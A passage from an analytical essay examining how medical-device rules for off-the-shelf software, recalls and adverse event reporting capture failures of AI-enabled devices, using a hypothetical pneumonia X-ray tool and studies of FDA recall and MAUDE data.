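The supplier trained the network on photographs, where printed letters can be good evidence (a lit sign on a car roof, for example, suggests a taxi). It would therefore expect the network to respond to lettering, and would not count that as an anomaly. The supplier could not have listed the fault, because it arises only when the firm trains the last layer on X-rays in which a stamp tends to accompany pneumonia.

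A firm can look beyond the supplier's list, and FDA recommends searching the literature and the internet for other users' experience with a component. If the firm had started from a network trained on the public chest X-ray collection that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied, such a search should have revealed the problem with chest drains, but it would not have revealed a shortcut that nobody had yet described.

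Updates cause a different problem. When the supplier of a file library fixes a bug, the firm can learn from the release notes which functions to retest. But a new version of the network that does better on photographs may change all 25 million of its numbers. The 2,048 outputs no longer mean what they did, so the firm has to retrain its last layer before the tool will work again. The firm is also supposed to assess whether the change could cause new hazards, and it could do so for any kind of patient.

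FDA advises firms to retest the full system when they adopt a new off-the-shelf component, because the component brings unknown logic paths and black-box tests support only some claims about it. For the pneumonia tool, this amounts to validating a new product. The firm can avoid that work by keeping the old version of the network, which has fewer drawbacks than keeping an old operating system, since old operating systems accumulate known security holes. A network that worked last year will still work, although the software that runs it may need patches.

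Many firms retrain the whole network on their own images, which makes it unclear whether the SOUP rules still apply. Few of the downloaded weights may survive unchanged. The firm has developed the resulting software for its own device, so it is no longer off the shelf, and the firm has records of its own part of the training. Strictly, the downloaded network is no longer in the device, though biases from its original training may remain. The rule on controlling development tools and settings should at least require the firm to record which network it started from, but it does not clearly require the firm to review that network's known faults.

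### Models that stay with the supplier

A hosted model runs on the supplier's computers, and the device sends it queries. This removes the strongest part of the SOUP approach, because the firm has no file to check and the supplier may be able to change the model without changing its name. Some suppliers offer fixed versions but can withdraw them. FDA has already warned that an ordinary component available today may not exist in two years.

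The firm can watch for unannounced changes by sending the model the same stored images every night and comparing its answers. If an update changes the answer on a share *p* of images, the chance that none of *n* stored images shows the change is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, assuming the stored images are a random sample of those seen in use. If a change affects one image in 500, a set of 300 images has a 55% chance of missing it and a set of 1,500 has a 5% chance. When the answers differ, the firm knows that something has changed, but not whether patients are better or worse off.

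Even this check is harder with large language models, because the same question can produce different answers. The UK government's *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report*, which covers a workshop on medical products built on these models, lists this variability as a risk. It adds that frequent updates make it difficult to keep an up-to-date understanding of a device's safety.

Unused abilities are another concern. FDA is wary of the excess functions in general-purpose operating systems because they make errors more likely, but a firm can often remove or disable them. A firm that uses a language model to summarise radiology reports cannot simply delete the model's ability to suggest drug doses, because the same parameters serve both tasks. It can instruct the model to refuse dosing requests and filter its output. The *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report*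 cautions that the manufacturer's intent does not always determine the output, especially without suitable guardrails.

Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt, in *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine*, see these models as a challenge to the European rules, which expect a manufacturer to define the intended use first and then estimate, reduce and monitor the risks in that order. The SOUP duties also start from the intended use, since the manufacturer specifies only what the component must do for that use. These duties work less well if the component readily does other things too.

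Suppliers have little reason to take on the responsibility. St John Lynch and colleagues report that Microsoft warns that its healthcare models are not intended for clinical use as they stand. They also report that the Consumer Technology Association, a US trade group, has urged FDA not to apply its quality system rules to developers of foundation models, the large pretrained models that others adapt. That would be consistent with the existing exemption for firms that make only components, and would leave device manufacturers relying on contracts to obtain records and notice of changes.

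### Why the approach worked for operating systems

The SOUP rules can be read as evidence that the inherited system could accommodate learned systems, because it can already accommodate a part that nobody in the firm understands. The firm states what it needs from the part, fixes the version, assumes that the part may fail and protects patients from the consequences. None of these steps obviously requires the part to be written code.

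A less hopeful reading is that the approach worked because operating systems and libraries come with specifications and have many users who report bugs. The standard requires neither, and its definition even covers the undocumented dose calculator, which may have had no users outside the firm. But the practical advice relies on both. The Johner Institute tells firms choosing a component to ask how widely others use it, to help judge how likely errors are, and whether its maker publishes bug lists. FDA does not treat undocumented proprietary software as off-the-shelf, which also excludes the components most likely to lack this support, though the guidance does not give that as the reason.

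Popular pretrained networks also have many users, but those users' experience does not accumulate in the same way. A library that misreads a file format does so for everyone who uses that format, so one good bug report lets the supplier fix it for all of them. Users of ResNet-50 each adapt it to a different task. When the pneumonia tool does badly at a second hospital, the firm will suspect its own training data, probably rightly, and will have nothing to report to the supplier. Researchers partly make up for this by publishing the faults they find in well-known models and image collections.

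I find the less hopeful reading more convincing for faults inside the component, although neither IEC nor FDA gives figures on how many such faults these duties have caught. The hopeful reading is more convincing where something outside the component can limit the harm. An infusion pump, for example, has a maximum safe rate, and a separate circuit can enforce it even if no one knows why the software failed. An answer of "no pneumonia" has no such limit, because any check that could detect a wrong answer would have to be able to read the X-ray.

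## What recall studies show

A recall means that a fault got past a firm's risk analysis, design work and testing, and that somebody then noticed it. Recall studies are therefore evidence of failures at the first three steps of capture and at least partial success at the last two, but they cannot count the faults that firms caught before release. The recall record for written software fits the inherited system fairly well, because ordinary reviews and tests could have found most of the recorded faults. The kinds of fault in the record for learned systems are much harder to identify.

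### Faults in written software

In *Failure Modes in Medical Device Software*, Wallace and Kuhn examined 383 software recalls from 1983 to 1997, covering devices such as insulin pumps, pacemakers, cardiac monitors and ultrasound systems. None of the failures had killed or seriously injured anyone, so the sample leaves out accidents like those of the Therac-25. The researchers had only the short descriptions in FDA's database, from which they could identify the type of fault in 342 cases.

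Logic faults made up 43% of the 342 faults, and calculation faults made up 24%. One logic fault made a device return to "off" after a power cut and give its operator false information. Calculation faults included wrong constants, rounding errors and mishandled limits. No other type exceeded 6%. Requirements faults were only 4%, which is probably an underestimate. If a device mishandled two events that happened together, an outsider could rarely tell whether the specification had omitted the combination or the programmer had overlooked it, and Wallace and Kuhn usually recorded a logic fault.

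For each type of fault, the researchers could name familiar practices that might have prevented or detected it, such as design review, code reading and unit tests. They concluded that generally accepted practices mattered more than any "silver bullet". This supports the approach of IEC 62304, which requires many of the same practices. But they could not find out which firms had used these practices, so the study shows that the practices could have caught the faults but not how often they do.

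Of 3,140 medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998, FDA attributed 242 (7.7%) to software, and 192 of those (79%) to changes made after release. Wallace and Kuhn put only 6% of faults under "change impact". The two figures are compatible because FDA looked at when a defect entered the software, while Wallace and Kuhn classified defects by type. For example, when a change broke a counting routine, they classified the fault as a calculation fault.

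Software has since caused a growing share of recalls. Wallace and Kuhn give 6% for 1983 to 1991, and a paper published by the National Academies gives 11.3% for 1999 to 2005. Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues (2013) found 14.7% for 2006 to 2011. They downloaded 13,413 recall records and merged those with the same reason, leaving 5,294 recalls. By searching for keywords and then reading the candidates, they identified 1,210 (22.9%) as computer-related, a category that includes battery and circuit failures. Software was at fault in 778 of these. Devices came to contain much more software, so the rising share does not show that software got worse.

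### Testing every pair of settings

Wallace and Kuhn also looked at how many conditions had to occur together to trigger each failure, which 109 of the reports were detailed enough to show. Some failures needed only one, such as a carbon dioxide alarm limit that users could set too high. Others needed two, as in a ventilator that could fail when its altitude setting was 0 metres and its flow was below 2.2 litres a minute. Only three failures needed more than two. The most complicated, in a pump, needed four: the patient had taken a demand dose, 31 days had passed, nobody had changed the pump's clock, and the battery was charged. Wallace and Kuhn calculated that testing all pairs of settings would have exposed 98% of the faults, though three exceptions in 109 makes it nearer 97%.

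Another of the recalled pumps stopped updating part of its display if it delivered a bolus (a single large dose) while in body weight mode. Pairwise testing can cover every such pair of conditions with few tests because each test covers many pairs at once. If a pump has three inputs with two settings each, there are eight possible combinations, but four tests cover every pair.

| Test | Dosing mode | Bolus | Power |
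|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Body weight | Yes | Battery |
| 2 | Body weight | No | Mains |
| 3 | Fixed rate | Yes | Mains |
| 4 | Fixed rate | No | Battery |

The first test exposes the display fault, even if the tester had no reason to suspect it.

The saving grows quickly with the number of inputs. Wallace and Kuhn give the example of a device with 20 inputs and 10 settings for each, which has 10²⁰ combinations, far too many to test. It has 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs of inputs, and each pair of inputs has 10 × 10 = 100 pairs of settings, so there are 19,000 pairs of settings to cover. Each test sets all 20 inputs and covers 190 of these pairs, so covering them all takes at least 100 tests. Wallace and Kuhn cite a method that does it in 180.

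An X-ray also consists of inputs with a fixed number of settings. ResNet-50, the downloaded network in the earlier example, usually takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 inputs, each of which might have 256 shades of grey. Because one image sets every pixel at once, about 131,000 artificial images can cover every pair of pixel values. A fast computer could run them in minutes, so the number of tests is not the obstacle.

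Nobody could judge whether the results were correct. Almost all of these images would look like static, and the firm's requirement does not cover them because it concerns patients. A pump tester, by contrast, can look up in the specification what the display should do during a bolus in body weight mode. Testing pairs of pixels is also the wrong way to find a shortcut, because a scanner's stamp covers hundreds of pixels and no two of them need affect the output on their own.

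Pairwise testing makes more sense if the tester instead lists features of the patient and the image, such as sex, position, disease and stamp. The tool does badly when pneumonia is present and the stamp is absent. A pairwise test would include that pair, but only if someone had thought to list the stamp.

Testing the tool on one image of the pair would not be enough either, because it still finds 60% of unstamped pneumonias and would probably pass, whereas the pump's display fails every time. Twenty images would be enough to expose a gap this large. The tool would miss about eight of them, and a tool that found 90% would miss eight or more only about once in 2,400 tests. Smaller gaps need more images, and every feature on the list creates more pairs to test.

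### Four counts of recalled AI devices

FDA keeps a list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorized, and four recent studies have matched this list with recall records. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about what firms disclose about their devices, but it also includes a search for recalls. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) is about the causes of recalls. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues) and *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) both look at whether devices with less clinical evidence are more likely to be recalled.

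| Study | Devices examined | Date of device list | Devices recalled | Recalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 691 | July 2023 | 40 (5.8%) | 113 |
| Chen and colleagues | 878 | March 2024 | Not given | 162 |
| Ren and colleagues | 903 | August 2024 | 43 (4.8%) | Not given |
| Lee and colleagues | 950 | November 2024 | 60 (6.3%) | 182 |

The totals differ mainly because the studies count different things. Suppose a firm finds one fault in software that runs on three of its scanners, and FDA gives each scanner its own recall number. A year later the firm recalls one of the scanners again for a loose cable. Ren and colleagues, who count devices, would get three. Lee and colleagues, who count each pairing of a recall number with a device, would get four. Alemzadeh and colleagues, who merge records with the same reason, would get two.

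The studies also cover different devices. Chen and colleagues excluded devices that came through premarket approval or De Novo review, a route for new kinds of low- and moderate-risk device. Lin and colleagues included both groups but used the oldest list.

These differences don't fully explain why the counts disagree. Lee and colleagues found 17 more recalled devices than Ren and colleagues on a list only 47 devices longer, and the two groups probably matched devices to recalls differently. Lin and colleagues report 113 recalls of 40 devices in one place and 111 recalls of 39 devices in another. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it "is not able to confirm" the numbers from Lee and colleagues. Still, the share of devices recalled was between 4% and 7% in all three studies that counted devices, which is close enough for most purposes.

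A few devices account for many of the recalls, so the number of recalled devices is more informative than the number of recalls. In the list by Lin and colleagues, one device had 27 recalls, and the five most-recalled devices had more than half of the total.

A recall of an AI-enabled device may also have nothing to do with AI. FDA's list includes whole scanners and laboratory machines that contain a learned component. Lin and colleagues quote recall reasons that include a probe handle that might crack, lubricating grease that left marks on head scans, and a scanner loud enough to damage hearing. Ren and colleagues found that 29 of 239 devices that combined software with hardware had been recalled (12.1%), compared with 14 of 664 software-only devices (2.1%). So about two-thirds of the recalled devices in their study had hardware that could have been at fault.

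### Early recalls and missing clinical studies

Lee and colleagues found that 79 of their 182 recalls (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate earlier research reported for all 510(k) devices. They suggest that the 510(k) process may overlook early performance failures. Part of the difference could arise because many AI devices are new. A device cleared in late 2023, for example, could not have had a third-year recall by November 2024.

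Lee and colleagues also estimated how long devices go without a recall, using a method that accounts for differences in time on the market. About 3.4% of devices had a first recall within one year, another 3.1% in the following two years and 1.7% in the two years after that. The yearly rate fell by about half after the first year and again after the third. Recalls come early, but the estimate does not show whether they come earlier than for comparable devices without AI.

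The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7) for devices whose public FDA summary reported no clinical validation as for devices whose summary reported some. If the missing validation caused the difference, better testing before release would prevent many recalls.

Ren and colleagues found a similar pattern in their raw figures. Firms recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. The gap shrinks when their statistical model adjusts for other differences between the devices. For a typical device that combines software with hardware and has no reported problems, the estimated risk of recall within a year is 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one.

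Ren and colleagues' main result is for devices whose study information was missing, which is not the same as having no study. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of recall at any given time, was 1.39, with a 95% interval from 0.84 to 3.52. Because the interval includes 1, the result is compatible with no association. They still report a higher risk because their criterion was an 80% probability that the ratio exceeded 1.

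Hardware may explain much of the disagreement. If makers of scanners are less likely to report a clinical study, and scanners are more likely to be recalled for problems with cables and grease, devices without studies will have more recalls even if the studies make no difference. Lee and colleagues adjusted for medical specialty, type of company and date of clearance, but not for hardware. Ren and colleagues adjusted for hardware and found it was one of the strongest predictors, with a hazard ratio of 4.45.

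However, the model may understate the harm of skipping a study. It adjusts for problems reported after release, which hides part of the harm if skipping a study leads to such problems. The method is also designed to pull weak effects towards zero. It would be hard to settle the question either way with 43 recalled devices and more than 30 variables.

Even if the association were real, it would be little evidence about shortcuts, because Lee and colleagues counted even a test on stored past data as validation. The pneumonia tool, which was tested on 100 cases from its home hospital, would probably have qualified as validated.

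### What the cause codes leave out

FDA's records give each recall a cause from a standard list. Chen and colleagues found 42 causes in the records, from "Storage" to "Labeling mix-ups". Six name software:

- Software design
- Software design change
- Software change control
- Software design manufacturing process
- Software manufacturing or software deployment
- Software in the use environment

The 162 recalls of AI devices fell under only 17 of the 42 causes. Software design accounted for 68 (42%), and 37 (23%) were listed as "under investigation by firm". Device design accounted for 13, and process design and process control for 11 each.

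None of the 42 causes refers to training data, a trained model or a change in the patient population. If the maker recalled the pneumonia tool, the recorded cause would depend on how the maker described the problem.

| The firm's description | Plausible cause on record |
|---|---|
| The tool relied on a scanner's stamp | Software design |
| The labelling should have limited the tool to hospitals with that scanner | Labeling design |
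| The second hospital used the tool on images it was not meant for | Use error |
| The tool misses cases and the firm does not know why | Unknown or undetermined by firm |

A researcher who later searched the records for shortcuts would find no code for them. Even if the hospital noticed the failure, which is the fourth step of capture, the records would not clearly show what it had noticed.

The label "use error" may be especially misleading. Ren and colleagues also classified the problems reported with these devices, and usage problems were the most common category among recalled devices, affecting 12 of the 43. They suggest that such problems may arise when hospitals use a device in settings that differ from the original ones. If so, some distribution shifts have been recorded as user errors.

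The code "software design" is too broad to identify failures of learned AI. In 2021, for example, Caption Health recalled ultrasound software that estimates ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the heart pumps out with each beat. The software could include unintended video frames and so give a wrong estimate. FDA recorded the cause as software design, which would fit either a programmer's mistake or an error by a trained network.

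Some recalls are unrelated to performance. In 2022 a firm told a customer to stop using a version of its retinal analysis software because some AI features might lack approval. FDA listed the cause as "No Marketing Application". Chen and colleagues found no AI device recalls with that cause, so this one presumably was not in their sample.

The stated reasons for recalls are more informative than counts of recall codes. Lin and colleagues give one example of a reason for each of their 40 recalled devices, and only one is clearly about how well a device detects disease: "Low sensitivity, resulting in delays in diagnosis and treatment". A badly chosen threshold could have caused that as easily as a learned shortcut. Another reason, "Incorrect measurements", is too vague to classify. Most of the rest are familiar software and hardware faults, such as flipped images, lost data, slow startup and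 the wrong patient's scan appearing on the screen. Because the paper gives only one example per device, there could still be learned failures among the other recalls of devices that were recalled many times.

The number of affected units can help identify the cause of a recall. In October 2025 the maker of DermaSensor, a device that helps doctors assess possible skin cancers, recalled it because it might not meet specifications and could give incorrect results. The notice, as reproduced in RecallCheck's *FDA Recall #Z-0583-2026*, lists a quantity of 343 with nine units affected. A software fault would affect every copy, so a problem confined to nine units probably came from something else, such as a sensor, though the stated reason alone would also fit a failing model.

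Lee and colleagues classed 109 of the 182 recalls they studied as diagnostic or measurement errors. This category describes the effect on the user rather than the cause, so the count doesn't show that models are failing either. A flipped scan or a stray video frame can produce a diagnostic error even when the model is good.

Studies also disagree about how often software causes recalls, for similar reasons. Lin and colleagues classified the reasons for recalls themselves and attributed 75.2% of recalls to software. In the data from Chen and colleagues, software codes account for 46% of recalls, or 60% if recalls still under investigation are excluded.

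Chen and colleagues write that many recalls of AI devices result from implicit assumptions in the design of algorithms, and they stress the risks of systems that keep learning after release. Both concerns are sensible, but a code like "software design" cannot confirm either, and they acknowledge in their limitations section that the databases lack detailed information on software faults.

Chen and colleagues found that 23% of AI device recalls were under investigation, compared with only 6% of the software-related recalls in their comparison group. This may be the most interesting result for the fifth step of capture, tracing the cause. The difference could mean that firms found it harder to trace failures in learned systems, or only that the AI device recalls were more recent. Comparing recalls of the same age would help separate these explanations, but Chen and colleagues do not do this.

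Lee and colleagues report that 108 of their 182 recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years. Those 20 cannot be unresolved just because they are recent, but a recall may stay open even when its cause is known, for example because repairing every machine takes time.

### When a repair is not a recall

Firms can also fix a learned system without a recall, because a change counts as a recall only if it remedies a violation of the law. According to FDA's *Distinguishing Medical Device Recalls from Medical Device Enhancements* (2014), a change that improves an already lawful device is an enhancement, and the firm does not have to file the report that FDA requires for corrections that reduce a risk to health. The change may still need a new premarket submission.

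FDA illustrates the difference with a blood test that the firm claims has a sensitivity of 95%, meaning it detects 95% of true cases. If the sensitivity has fallen to 90% and the firm restores it to 95%, that is generally a recall. If the test still achieves 95% and the firm raises it to 98%, that is an enhancement. The classification depends on what the firm claimed, not on how many patients benefit from the change.

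Suppose the maker of the pneumonia tool retrains it on images from 20 hospitals, and the share of cases it finds at the second hospital rises from 60% to 92%. If the firm promised 90% at any hospital in the labelling, the old version did not perform as represented and the update is a recall. If the firm accurately reported in the labelling that the tool found 92% of cases in a test at one hospital, it could argue that the update is an enhancement. FDA might disagree, since under its guidance a new failure mode or a rising failure rate is a sign that a device does not perform as represented. But the firm normally decides first, and FDA may never hear about the update.

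The firm need not be acting in bad faith. It may retrain its tool every year as more data comes in, and happen to remove the shortcut without knowing it was there. Patients at the second hospital would be safer, but nobody would have noticed the failure or traced its cause, and it would not appear in any recall study. Lee and colleagues list the exclusion of software updates not labelled as recalls as a limitation of their study.

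Hand-written software has the same loophole. Alemzadeh and colleagues found that manufacturers dealt with 80% of software recalls by releasing a new version or a patch, so a recall and a routine update can be technically identical. But someone who corrects a line of code generally knows what was wrong with it, and therefore whether the old version broke a requirement, whereas retraining a model can remove a fault that nobody has identified.

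### Do few recalls mean that the system works?

About 94% of AI-enabled devices have never been recalled, which a defender of the inherited system could take as a sign of success. The counts from Chen and colleagues seem to support this view, at 0.18 recalls per device for AI-enabled devices and 0.26 for all other 510(k) devices. Lin and colleagues also describe the recall rate they found as lower than the rates for devices without AI.

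Differences in time on the market make this comparison unreliable. AI-enabled devices are newer on average, so they have had fewer years in which to be recalled, which biases the comparison in their favour. But the recall data that Chen and colleagues used begins only in 2002, according to FDA's *Device Recall Overview*. Any earlier recalls of older devices are missing, which may bias the comparison in the other direction.

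A larger problem is that the number of recalls is roughly the number of faults in released devices, multiplied by the share that somebody notices and the share of those that lead to a recall. Suppose that 100 devices have a fault that makes them crash and another 100 rely on a shortcut. Users notice 90% of the crashes but only 10% of the shortcuts, and firms issue recalls for 80% of the crashes and 50% of the shortcuts that users notice. There will then be 72 recalls for crashes and five for shortcuts, so shortcuts will make up only 6% of the recalls even though they are half of the faults.

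These shares are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones, but the real values of *n* very likely differ in this direction. Wallace and Kuhn note that many of the failures in their sample were visible in the device's behavior, such as a part moving unexpectedly or a drug being delivered at the wrong rate. A radiologist found the chest drain problem only by reviewing a model's mistakes.

The small number of learned failures on record could also mean that they are rare. Many AI-enabled devices do modest jobs, such as measuring an organ or sharpening an image, and a doctor often checks the result. The recall studies don't rule out this explanation. A low recall rate is weak evidence because both explanations predict it, and for the same reason it isn't evidence that shortcuts are common.

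To show that the inherited system prevents failures, a study would need a comparison group of similar devices made without it. None of the four studies has one, because FDA's quality rules apply to the makers of all these devices. Comparing different periods does not solve the problem, because other things change too. Software's share of recalls rose after the 1997 design controls took effect, but the amount of software was also growing, so the rise does not show that the controls made software worse.

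The data that Lin and colleagues published may already allow something close to a comparison. The public summaries for 347 of their 691 devices mentioned no international safety standard, while those for 293 mentioned at least one IEC standard, though not necessarily IEC 62304. Anyone could compare the two groups' recall rates, but the result would be hard to interpret. A firm can follow a standard without mentioning it. Many of IEC's best-known standards also concern electrical equipment, so the firms that cite IEC probably include more makers of scanners and other hardware. Those devices are the most likely to be recalled, so a simple comparison could make the standards look harmful.

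## What adverse event reports show

Adverse event reports reflect the fourth step of capture, noticing a failure in use, more directly than recalls do, because a firm must file them whether or not it changes the device. Most reports on devices that use trained models describe broken machinery, poor input or user error. This could mean that the models seldom fail, or that the reporting system has no good way to record how they fail.

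### What firms must report

FDA publishes the reports in MAUDE, the Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience database, which dates from 1999, according to FDA's *MDR Data Files*. A manufacturer has 30 calendar days to report an event after learning of it. The limit is five days if the manufacturer must act to prevent a risk of substantial harm to public health, as FDA's *Adverse Event Reporting for Medical Devices Under Emergency Use Authorization (EUA)* explains. Patients and doctors may also report voluntarily.

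The Code of Federal Regulations, in *How does FDA define the terms used in this part?*, defines a malfunction as a device's failure to meet its performance specifications or otherwise "perform as intended". Those specifications include every claim in the device's labelling. A firm must report a malfunction only if a recurrence would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury. In practice this threshold is low. The University of Texas Medical Branch's *Medical Device Failure or Malfunction Policy Term Definition* treats a malfunction as reportable if the chance of such harm is "not remote".

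The rule for actual deaths and injuries is wider. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2002), a device may have "caused or contributed" to one through its design, its labelling or a user's error. A hospital therefore has to report it when a nurse misreads a pump and seriously injures a patient, but usually has nothing to report if the nurse notices the mistake in time, because nobody was hurt and the pump worked.

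In principle, these rules cover the pneumonia tool. Suppose the tool is labelled as finding 90% of cases at any hospital. At the second hospital it finds 60%, so it does not meet its specifications, and a missed pneumonia can kill. The firm would have to report the malfunction within 30 days of learning about it. But the hospital is unlikely to notice the shortfall unless someone counts the missed cases, so the firm may never learn of it and never have to report it.

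### What researchers found in the reports

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study of MAUDE reports from January 2015 to October 2021. The researchers in that earlier study started with 508 devices that various lists described as AI. They checked approval documents and marketing material for signs that each device with a report used machine learning, which left 266 reports on 25 devices. Two researchers classified every report independently, then settled their differences.

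Problems with the data going into the device accounted for 218 of the 266 reports (82%). In 203 of those reports, the device captured no data at all. Scans stopped halfway, parts came loose and machine arms moved without a command. Only 15 reports concerned flawed data, such as images with artefacts that might confuse a model.

The headline figure mostly reflects one model of mammography machine, which accounted for 184 of the 266 reports. If all 184 concerned image capture, then input problems made up 34 of the other 82 reports (41%), and problems inside the device made up as many as 28 (34%), compared with only 11% in the full sample.

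Of the 28 problems inside a device, 25 were algorithm errors, including wrong heart rates, insulin doses that were too high and a wrong prediction of ovulation. Even these errors may not have come from a learned component. In one case, software that estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from a CT scan missed a serious narrowing. The software uses a trained network to pick out the arteries and then a physics model to calculate the flow, and the report did not show which part failed.

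Only 18 reports described problems with how somebody used the device, but 10 of those (56%) described harm, compared with 33 of the 248 reports of problems with the device itself (13%). Reports of use problems were therefore 4.2 times as likely to describe harm (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 7). Five of the reports came from people who had a heart attack while a home heart monitor showed a normal rhythm. The monitor looks for irregular rhythms and cannot detect a heart attack. The manufacturer attributed these events to user error, although a frightened person could easily take "normal" to mean healthy.

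The reporting rules probably inflate the ratio. A firm must report a harmless malfunction if it could be dangerous if it happened again, but it generally does not have to report a harmless user error, so the use problems that reach MAUDE are disproportionately the harmful ones. Counting only 57 unreported, harmless use errors would make the two rates of harm equal.

Handley and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Related Safety Issues Associated with FDA Medical Device Reports*, examined more directly whether AI was involved. They judged 25.2% of 429 reports to be possibly related to AI, and found that another 34.5% contained too little information to tell. If AI played a part in every case in both groups, its share would be about 60%. The share could also be well below 25%, since the reports in the first group were only possibly related to AI. The reports don't contain enough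 information to narrow this range.

Babic and colleagues assembled the largest of the three samples, linking 943 reports to a set of 823 AI devices that FDA authorized from 2010 to 2023. Malfunctions made up 91% of the reports, against 77% for devices without AI. The two products with the most reports were a laboratory machine that identifies microbes, with 319, and a home blood glucose monitor, with 275.

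They also state that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for other devices. This is hard to reconcile with their own table of reports by product code, FDA's label for a type of device. The four largest codes account for 776 of the 943 reports, or 82%, and four individual devices should not account for more than that. The reports are heavily concentrated by either figure, but the contrast with other devices may be weaker than stated.

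It is also debatable whether the glucose monitor belongs in the sample. The study of the 266 reports excluded many glucose meters because their approval documents gave no sign that the meters themselves used machine learning. If Babic and colleagues had applied the same test, they might have excluded 29% of their reports.

Much of the information that would help explain a failure is missing. The table compares the AI sample with device reports in general.

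| Information | Missing from reports on AI devices | Missing from device reports in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The location matters most for detecting a shortcut like the scanner stamp. If ten reports of missed pneumonia all came from one hospital, an analyst might ask what was different about its scanners. Without a location, the ten reports would look unrelated. The manufacturer may know which customer complained, but an outside researcher using these fields cannot find out. Nine in ten of all device reports also lack a location, so this gap is hardly specific to AI.

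The categories can also mislead. Both deaths in the sample involved users of the glucose monitor, but the reports indicated no link to the device. One injury followed a false negative from the heart software, which the manufacturer traced to an analyst's mistake. A platform for monitoring patients remotely had only two reports, which would put it near the bottom of a ranking by number of reports, but both described emergency alerts that never reached the right people.

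### A fault that no single report can show

Some failures cannot appear in individual reports, as Babic and colleagues explain with an example. If a tool tells a patient that there is an 80% chance of a disease and the patient turns out not to have it, the tool has not necessarily made a mistake. An 80% chance of disease leaves a 20% chance of no disease.

Now suppose the tool gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having the disease, and only 30 have it. The tool is miscalibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities do not match how often the disease occurs. If each patient independently had an 80% chance, about 80 would have the disease, and the chance of seeing 30 or fewer would be below 1 in 10²⁶. The fault is obvious from the 100 results together but not from any single result, because the tool gave each of the 70 healthy patients a 20% chance of being healthy.

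Collecting more reports does not solve the problem unless someone also counts the patients who received the same prediction. Suppose that FDA receives ten reports of healthy patients to whom the tool gave an 80% chance of disease. If 50 patients at the hospital received that prediction, about ten would be healthy even if the tool were well calibrated. If only 14 did, the tool is badly wrong. The reports would be the same in both cases, and MAUDE does not include the number of patients, so nobody could tell from the database which was true.

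A full set of results can reveal the fault after only a few patients. If a well-calibrated tool gave ten patients a score of 80%, three or fewer of them would have the disease only about once in 1,200 times. A hospital could do this check in a spreadsheet if it recorded the scores and followed up every patient, including those who did well.

Several other failures of learned systems also exist only across patients, or are visible only there.

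| Failure | What it means | Least evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | Stated probabilities do not match outcomes | Outcomes for a group of patients with similar scores |
| Subgroup gap | The tool makes more errors for one group than for another | Error rates for both groups |
| Covariate shift | The patients or images differ from those in training | The mix of inputs now and in training |
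| Concept drift | The same inputs come to predict a different outcome | Inputs and outcomes from two periods or places |
| Instability | Two medically similar patients get very different answers | A comparison of at least one such pair |

Covariate shift and concept drift, two kinds of distribution shift, are not adverse events under the rules. Babic and colleagues imagine a diabetes tool that a firm trains on obese younger men and then sells for use on older men who are not obese. The two groups may have the same rate of diabetes but different signs of it, so the tool may gradually get worse without any single reading looking like a breakdown.

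A shortcut, such as a model's reliance on a stamp in the image, is a partial exception because an engineer can expose it by covering the stamp on a single image. But an engineer who reads a report of one missed pneumonia has little reason to try this, and the misses happen on images with no stamp to cover. The engineer would need to see a pattern across patients to think of the test.

Some failures of learned AI can be recognised from a single case, usually because the output is obviously wrong. According to a June 2025 report, Sonio Detect, a program that analyses fetal ultrasound scans, attached labels to the wrong body parts. Anyone trained to read the scans can see such an error. The report did not mention harm to any patient, and Samsung Medison, which owns the program, said the report did not indicate a safety issue.

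### The TruDi sinus navigation system

The best-known reports on an AI device concern the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. Reuters investigated the device in a February 2026 article, which Tuoi Tre News published as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). The device had been on sale for about three years when its seller, Acclarent, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning. FDA had received eight unconfirmed reports before then, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury, and has received at least 100 since.

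At least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, according to the reports. In most of these cases, the system allegedly gave surgeons the wrong position for their instruments. One patient reportedly leaked cerebrospinal fluid from the nose, and a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of another patient's skull. Two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery, following operations in June 2022 and May 2023. Both sued in Texas.

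One of the suits alleges that the product was arguably safer before the AI was added, and that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify the allegations, and Acclarent denies them. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, said there was "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between the system or its AI and any alleged injury. It said the reports show only that surgeons were using a TruDi system when something went wrong. Both suits were still under way when Reuters published.

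The number of reports per year rose roughly ninefold, from fewer than three (eight in about three years) to 25 (100 in about four years). That would be alarming if surgeons had used the system equally often in both periods, but Reuters gives no count of operations. If they used it nine times as often after 2021, the rate per operation did not change. FDA also sometimes receives several reports of the same incident.

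The AI's function adds to the doubt. According to Acclarent, the software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon picks. Most of the injury reports instead concern the displayed position of the instrument. An error in the learned part could conceivably mislead a surgeon about that position, but so could an ordinary tracking fault.

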